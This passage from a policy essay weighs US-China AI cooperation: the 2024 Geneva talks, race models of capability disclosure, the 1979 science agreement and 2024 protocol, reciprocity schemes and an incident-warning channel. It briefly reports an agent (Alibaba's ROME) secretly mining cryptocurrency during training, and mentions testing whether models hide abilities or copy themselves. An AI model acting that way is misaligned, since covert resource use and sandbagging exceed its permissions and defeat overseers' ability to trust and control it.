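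The usual explanation is that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent foreign-policy officials. The Carnegie Endowment, Knight and Singer, and MacCarthy and Schonander all write this, but they are not fully independent sources, since Singer works at Carnegie and MacCarthy and Schonander draw on Knight and Singer's essay. They also differ on what the meeting was about. MacCarthy and Schonander write that it focused on military uses of AI, while Carnegie describes an American team ready to discuss the most extreme risks. The delegation lists only partly support the explanation, because China did send officials from its technology ministries, though those officials may have had little technical knowledge or little freedom to use it.

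*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 policy and company documents collected in April 2024, a month before the talks. The American and Chinese texts overlapped at least moderately on every major category of risk except privacy, so a lack of common ground on paper does not seem to have been the problem. The two governments could share concerns in their documents and still want to discuss different topics in person.

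The Geneva talks are weak evidence that Washington would learn more. The Americans learned how much more Beijing cared about export controls than about safety, but China had complained publicly about those controls for years. The talks are even weaker evidence that China would come away with American technical knowledge, as some fear. If the participants' accounts are right, the Chinese delegation showed little interest in the safety knowledge the Americans had come to discuss.

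But neither side had much chance to learn technical details. American officials had ruled out technical collaboration beforehand, according to *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*. The talks also lasted only one day. Chinese institutions have since become more interested in catastrophic risks. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, which required neither side to reveal anything technical. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls this their first substantive joint statement on AI and national security.

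Geneva is more useful as a warning about who attends such meetings. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, because companies and universities know most about the newest models while governments make the decisions. Knight and Singer suggest including people who are outside government but close to it, such as researchers at Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Those researchers would have more to teach Western members than diplomats would, and would also learn more themselves.

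### Does it help to know where a rival stands?

Chu assumes that Washington is safer if it knows how far China has got. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that this is only sometimes true. In their mathematical model, two states race to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each starts with a capability, *x*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 to 1. Safety takes effort away from the race, so a state's performance is *x* − *s*. The first state's chance of winning is

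1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

where the lead is its performance minus its rival's. The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. If *m* is zero, each state wins half the time whatever it does. If *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and a lead of 0.5 about 95%.

The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally. A state values its own successful win at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's successful win at 1 − η, where η stands for enmity. When η is 1, a state considers its rival's successful win as bad as a disaster.

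Knowing each other's capabilities has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart have less reason to take risks, because the leader can afford to be careful and the other state is unlikely to catch up. States that discover they are close cut back sharply on safety, because a little extra speed could decide the race. In the extreme case, where even the smallest lead always wins, the chance of disaster is

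1 − gap / η

or zero if the gap in capability is at least as large as η. If η is 0.9, a gap of 0.45 gives a 50% chance of disaster and a gap of 0.09 gives a 90% chance. The percentages are not forecasts, but they show how steeply the danger rises as the states draw level.

In the main simulation, openness about capabilities was safer than secrecy when *m* was below about 6, and more dangerous above that. In the model, it was always at least as safe for states not to know even their own capability as to know only their own, although no real government would choose such ignorance.

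Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War examples. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build more missiles of its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned the Soviet Union had only four. Credible information might have prevented that rush. In contrast, the Soviet launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, helped start the space race by publicly revealing that the two countries were close.

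Public estimates already put the gap between American and Chinese AI at months, not years, so a joint agency would mostly add knowledge of unreleased models. Both sides might relax if it revealed that American laboratories were much further ahead than they seemed, or take more risks if it revealed that they were almost level with Chinese ones. But *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a related model in which, as Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise it, a larger gap lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones.

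How decisive the race is also remains uncertain. Emery-Xu and colleagues think states are more likely to believe a race is decisive when they expect quick progress. In 2023 they cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, and they warned against hype. By 2026, as Xiao notes, the heads of leading laboratories in both countries were openly discussing how to prepare for human-level AI. Because expectations have changed, revealing that the race is close is probably more dangerous now than it was in 2023.

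Their model assumes that whatever states learn about each other is true. In a real agency, a member could exaggerate its progress to discourage a rival or hide it to avoid attention, so the agency would need to check capability claims. Verification also matters if both sides want to slow down. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies facing a high risk of disaster would rather stop if their rivals stop too. If they cannot easily see whether a rival has stopped, the race turns into a war of attrition, in which each waits for the others to give up first. An agency might help more by confirming that a rival has paused than by announcing exactly how capable the rival's models are.

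### How the side that learns less can still gain

A country can benefit from an exchange in which it learns nothing, if the other side's accidents would harm it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American experts teach Chinese testers a better way to contain a model. China gains knowledge worth 9 units, and the United States gains none. The method also cuts the yearly chance of a serious Chinese accident from 3% to 2%. If such an accident would do 1,000 units of harm to each country, the lower risk is worth 10 units to each, which leaves the United States 10 units better off and China 19.

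Under Grieco's formula, the United States should refuse the exchange only if *k*, its concern about the gap in gains, exceeds about 1.1. If the accident would harm only China, the United States would gain nothing, and any concern about the gap would be enough reason to refuse. The case for unequal exchange is therefore strongest for dangers that cross borders easily, such as a model that spreads through computer networks or helps someone make a contagious virus.

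Emery-Xu and colleagues give another reason to care about a rival's safety. In one version of their model, the loser of the race can also cause a disaster, for example by running risky tests before the winner finishes. Each state then bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness, so it spends less on safety and the overall risk rises. AI resembles this version because a laboratory can cause a serious accident without having the world's best model.

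The United States acted on this logic in the early 1960s, when it shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It did so to make an accidental war less likely, not to learn from Soviet engineers. Bucknall and colleagues, citing political scientist Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study *Keep your enemies safer*, explain that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing secrets about the weapons.

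Ding's study also explains why such help is often harder to give. A rival can copy a simple device from a description, but more complex safety technology depends on tacit knowledge, so scientists from both countries have to work together and trust each other, which makes it easier to reveal something about the weapons by accident. In AI, a government could describe the basic idea of an incident alert in a page or two, but teaching someone to test whether a model is hiding its abilities might take months of joint work on real models. The visiting testers would learn a good deal about those models.

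Unequal sharing can also be part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a deal in which the leader in a technology shares some discoveries and the other side agrees not to pursue a dangerous one. The deal can hold without an outside enforcer because both sides do better by keeping it. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, it works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power while checking that they do not divert material to weapons. A joint AI agency that dealt only with safety would share much less than the IAEA does, and China, which has already built models close to the frontier, would probably want a great deal in return for any limit on its own work.

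Helping a rival with safety can also backfire if it encourages the rival to move faster. A Chinese laboratory that trusted its new containment method might run a more dangerous model inside it, or release its next model several months earlier. In the invented example, the United States would lose its entire benefit if this raised the yearly chance of an accident back to 3%. American members would therefore want to know how Chinese laboratories used the method after learning it, but those laboratories do not currently share that information.

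## Agreements that tried to make scientific exchange reciprocal

American members could demand that information under an agreement that required each side to give something comparable to what it received. The American and Chinese governments have tried such agreements in other sciences, where Americans also complained that China was learning more.

### The science agreement of 1979

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US–China Science and Technology Agreement on 31 January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. It promised cooperation based on "equality, reciprocity, and mutual benefit", and set common terms for joint projects and for exchanging researchers, students and information. Information from joint projects was to be public unless the two sides agreed otherwise. The agreement left government agencies to arrange the details, and by 2024 they had added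 about 30 protocols and 40 sub-agreements, in fields from farming to nuclear safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024).

Critics in Congress came to see the agreement as one-sided. In 2017 American patent officials identified over 400 Chinese patents that were tied to projects under the agreement and had brought the United States no commercial benefit. Student exchange was also uneven, with about 124,350 Chinese graduate students in the United States in 2023 and a reported 469 Americans studying in China. When the agreement came up for renewal that year, Mike Gallagher, the Republican chair of a House committee on China, said that extending it "would only further jeopardize our research and intellectual property", according to *Amid US-China rivalry, a landmark science deal faces new scrutiny*.

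The patent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Congressional Research Service does not say how many American patents came from the same projects. The student figures also do not show which country gained more, since Chinese graduate students do a lot of research for American laboratories and many stay in the United States.

Defenders of the agreement point mainly to its health benefits. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* credits the cooperation with a decades-long study that helped prevent millions of birth defects, and with influenza monitoring that was critical to improving the seasonal vaccine. The United States has no easy substitute for Chinese help with influenza, because vaccine makers need samples of the strains in circulation and someone in China has to collect the ones circulating there, so p in the marginal-gain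 formula is close to zero.

For the same reason, China can do harm by refusing to share. The Congressional Research Service notes reports that China has withheld strains needed for American vaccines, and that in 2019 it cut off access to coronavirus work in Wuhan that the United States had funded. Both camps can therefore cite influenza, because the United States gained a great deal when China shared, but forty years of promised reciprocity did not guarantee that China would.

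### The 2024 protocol

The US-China science and technology cooperation agreement lapsed in August 2024 after a series of short extensions. On 13 December the two governments signed a protocol that renewed it for five years, with several changes that Washington had sought. The old agreement had also encouraged cooperation between universities. *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024) reports that the new one covers only basic research between governments and excludes critical and emerging technologies. Washington's official list of those technologies includes AI, so the renewed agreement excludes the field in which a joint AI agency would work.

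Within that narrower scope, the protocol is more specific about each side's obligations. Each government must use its "best efforts" to help the other's staff and equipment enter and leave promptly, and to give the staff access to relevant places, institutions, data and materials. Neither should arbitrarily detain participants or stop them from leaving the country. The two sides also promise to share "complete and timely data" from joint work and to set up a way to resolve disputes that their agencies cannot settle.

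The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* reads these terms as a firm requirement that American researchers receive documented access in proportion to what Chinese researchers receive in the United States. The wording that CSIS quotes seems weaker, because a government can use its best efforts and still refuse access, and each country's own laws still apply. These include China's 2021 Data Security Law, which has already made Chinese data harder for foreigners to work with.

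National rules have overridden agreements to share before. According to China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), by the lawyer Mark Cohen, the old agreement required the two sides to share rights to joint inventions fairly, but a Chinese regulation gave China ownership of improvements made there. The regulation prevailed in Chinese law because it came from the State Council, China's cabinet, while a single ministry had negotiated the agreement. The United States brought a case at the World Trade Organization, which led Beijing to change the regulation a year later, in March 2019.

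Cohen also points out that the 2024 protocol does not require the two sides to share information about patents resulting from their work. When the agreement next comes up for renewal, Congress may have no better data on who gained than it had in 2017.

The new terms did not satisfy the critics. John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor, called the renewal an attempt to tie the hands of the incoming Trump administration. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the House had recently passed a bill to require 15 days' notice to Congress, human rights protections and curbs on research with military uses before any extension, but the bill had not become law.

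There has been too little exchange since then to test the protocol properly. In July 2025 the State Department closed the office of about 17 staff that negotiated and oversaw such agreements, according to FedScoop's *State Department layoffs cut science, tech offices deeper than anticipated*. CSIS described cooperation between the two governments that year as highly constrained. In May 2026, *Shifting tech landscape*, from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, reported that the agreement continued in narrower form, but the examples it gave of recent exchange were mostly student programmes, seminars and unofficial dialogues.

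Other policies have discouraged scientific exchange. In July 2026 the Pentagon added Fudan University, whose researchers tested whether AI models could copy themselves, to a list of foreign institutions it accuses of "problematic activities". The list names 130 institutions, 88 of them Chinese, according to China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026). Joint research was also declining well before the protocol. The Quincy Institute reports that papers with both American and Chinese authors fell from about 55,000 in 2017 to 45,000 in 2022, and that joint work on advanced neural networks has more than halved over a decade.

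### A research centre with rules about ownership

The two governments had tried more detailed rules in clean energy. In November 2009 Barack Obama and Hu Jintao announced the $150 million U.S.-China Clean Energy Research Center, which worked on cleaner coal, cleaner vehicles and more efficient buildings. Over 1,000 people from American universities, national laboratories and companies took part.

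The centre's rules distinguished between background intellectual property, which participants had developed outside the centre, and inventions from its joint projects. Each of the three research programmes needed a written plan setting out ownership rights before its projects could start. Participants had to negotiate in good faith to grant partners in the other country non-exclusive licences to joint inventions. The American side also organised training and free legal advice.

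The U.S.-China Clean Energy Research Center claimed in its 2013–14 report that these plans let partners contribute their best ideas with confidence. But *U.S.-China Cooperation* (2016), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that American participants had shared background intellectual property with Chinese organisations in only three of more than 80 projects. Companies told the auditors that sharing with any potential competitor was risky, and three also worried about how well Chinese law would protect them. Still, eight of the 12 participating organisations that discussed the issue called the plans helpful, and one American participant had used its plan to turn down a Chinese company's request for an exclusive licence.

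This counts against the idea that Americans give everything away as soon as they meet with Chinese partners. Hamel found that Western engineers often talked too freely in business alliances, but companies that expect to compete with a partner can evidently be careful. Good ownership rules made the risk clearer but didn't give companies a reason to take it.

Some American and Chinese teams agreed to exchange battery test data instead. Learning how a battery ages means discharging it over and over, which can take months or years, so sharing results saved the teams months of testing. The arrangement worked because both sides needed the data and could use it without learning how to make the other's battery. The results of slow, expensive AI tests, such as human uplift trials, might suit the same kind of exchange if testers left out the most dangerous details.

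Nobody seems to have established which country gained more from the centre. GAO credited it with 15 new products by the end of 2015, but the auditors were not asked to compare the two countries' gains. The US Energy Department had also set no targets for its main measures of success, so it was unclear how significant the results were. By February 2020, about ten years after the centre's launch, the department had set the targets GAO recommended.

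Officials on both sides praised the centre, while some American companies complained that it had helped Chinese competitors, notably in electric vehicles. China has since become the world's largest maker of electric cars, but the centre probably played only a small part in that, because Americans shared so little of their earlier work.

### A report that uses only published evidence

The International AI Safety Report largely avoids the problem, because it does not require anyone to disclose withheld information. It reviews existing evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how to reduce the risks, and does not recommend policies. Governments commissioned it at Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Independent experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio write it, with advice from a panel nominated by about 30 countries and several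 international organisations. China nominated Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to the panel for the first full edition, in January 2025.

A laboratory that follows the research will already know most of what is in a shared summary, so neither side leaks much through it. Officials gain more, because few of them have time to read hundreds of papers. The summary may also help American and Chinese officials discuss the same risks in the same terms.

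But a review of published evidence cannot provide warning of a development that a company has not announced. Writing of the first International AI Safety Report finished on 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done far better than earlier models on several difficult tests, and Bengio had to add a note about the results before publication. OpenAI's staff must have known about them earlier. A joint agency that only reviewed published evidence would be safe and fairly cheap, but it would not give members the unpublished test results that might justify creating it.

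Unofficial dialogues have similar strengths. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held 12 rounds of talks on AI since 2019 and published a glossary that sets American definitions beside Chinese ones, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). The essay attributes their survival partly to private funding. Writing a glossary also doesn't require either side to reveal much, which probably helps.

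### Matching each disclosure

A joint agency that wanted information its members withhold could require them to exchange it item by item. A Chinese laboratory, for example, would hand over one unpublished test report for every one it received. This could still be unfair, because the reports could differ greatly in value.

Suppose each side holds ten reports, worth 1 through 10 units, and they agree to swap five. A side that picks its reports at random gives away 27.5 units on average. If the other side classifies its five best reports as secret, it gives away only 15. The agency's records would still show five reports from each side. Once the first side noticed, it could classify its own best reports, and the exchange would become fair at 15 units each. But the agency would then circulate only the least useful reports, worth 30 of the 110 units available.

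Washington also cannot guarantee that it will have a report to share, because its reviews of unreleased models are voluntary and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can refuse to provide one. If Washington fails to deliver, China can stop sharing too, even if Chinese laboratories are willing to share. Experience at the clean energy centre suggests that American companies would refuse fairly often. Beijing has more power over its companies but may well use it to prevent disclosure.

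### Charging a minimum contribution

An agreement could instead require members to contribute a minimum amount of information in return for access to everyone's. For each new frontier model, say, they might have to submit tests for cyberattacks, biological misuse and loss of control. Members would then not have to negotiate every report. In the earlier example of an open and a closed side, the two gained equally when the closed side contributed 24 units, so a minimum of 24 would have resolved the American complaint.

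An agency cannot measure knowledge in units, however. It would have to count reports or check that they covered the required subjects, and a member could meet either standard with reports of little value. A Chinese member might send results from tests of political content, or results that, like CAICT's, omit the models' names. The agency could make this harder by requiring model names, scoring rules and failed cases. A government could still classify the results for its strongest model and submit thorough results for an older one.

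Excluding members that fall short also works best on those that badly want access. The laboratory with the strongest model and the best tests has the least to learn from the others, so it could refuse to contribute without losing much. Punishing the whole country for that refusal would hurt its more cooperative laboratories, while excluding only the one laboratory would deprive the agency of the information other members most wanted.

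### Giving staff equal access

Equal access for staff comes closest to the terms of the 2024 protocol and could help with tacit knowledge. The Quincy Institute proposes recording each project in a register before work begins and measuring access by days on site, hours on shared instruments and dataset size. That would make an obvious imbalance easier to prove.

Still, a day in a conference room would count the same as a day with the people running the tests. If both sides exchanged ten testers but one declared its best laboratory secret, the other side would learn less despite sending as many people. Members also have to use the access they get, and few Americans have gone to study in China.

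A government can bind the companies that choose to take part in an exchange. The U.S. Department of State's *Intellectual Property Amendment to U.S.-China Science and Technology Protocol* (2018) requires each side to ensure, by contract if necessary, that the other can obtain its agreed rights from participants. A joint agency could use similar contracts to give visiting testers access. Such contracts would not bind a company that declined to sign, and the 2024 protocol left companies out. Even willing laboratories might need official permission, since China restricts foreign travel by leading AI staff and the American order of June 2026 treated a foreigner's use of a model as an export.

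MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid such bargains. They favour "parallel" exchange, a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which each side shares its methods regardless of what the other does. One company's refusal would therefore not stop the whole exchange. But parallel exchange does nothing to make a secretive member share more, so it suits information that a country would benefit from sharing even if it got nothing back.

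### An exchange of incident warnings

Warnings about AI incidents are a promising case for reciprocity because both sides could need the same kind of help. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, worked on a proposal for exchanging these warnings before the two governments agreed on an official channel in September 2026. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh, defines an incident as a distinct event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. A model that slowly becomes less reliable would not count.

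If criminals stole the weights of an American model and used it to attack power companies in the United States and China, one arrangement in the proposal would have the State Department alert China's Foreign Ministry, while CAISI handled the technical details with China's internet regulator. The Americans might say when the theft occurred, roughly what the model can do and how to recognise an attack. They would not need to send the weights, explain how the model was built or name a suspect. Chinese power companies could prepare, and Washington would have reason to expect a similar warning if a Chinese model were stolen.

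Participation would be voluntary, and neither country would have to match each warning it received with one of its own, since one might have three incidents in a year and the other none. Elmgren and Koh recognise that Beijing might demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier channels. They think the best protection is for both governments to fear the same events. A shared danger gives each side a reason to warn the other, which a reciprocity clause cannot do.

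The channel would also have to work when relations were bad. The existing defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice for a call, and Chinese officials did not answer the leaders' hotline after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Under the proposal, civilian agencies would therefore run the channel and keep it in regular use between emergencies.

The proposal would not entirely solve the problems of secrecy and uncooperative companies. It excludes clearly hostile acts by states, so a government could keep quiet about an accident by treating it as a military matter. A government also cannot pass on incidents that its companies have not reported, and Elmgren and Koh describe domestic incident reporting in both countries as underdeveloped. But an incident that causes damage across the border is harder to hide than a test result, because the other side may notice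 the damage.

The narrow definition limits what either side would learn. Alibaba's ROME agent, which secretly mined cryptocurrency during training, would probably not have qualified, because it put nobody in immediate danger. Testers could still learn a lot from near misses like this. The two sides could discuss some of them in the routine exchanges the proposal recommends, if the companies were willing to tell their governments.
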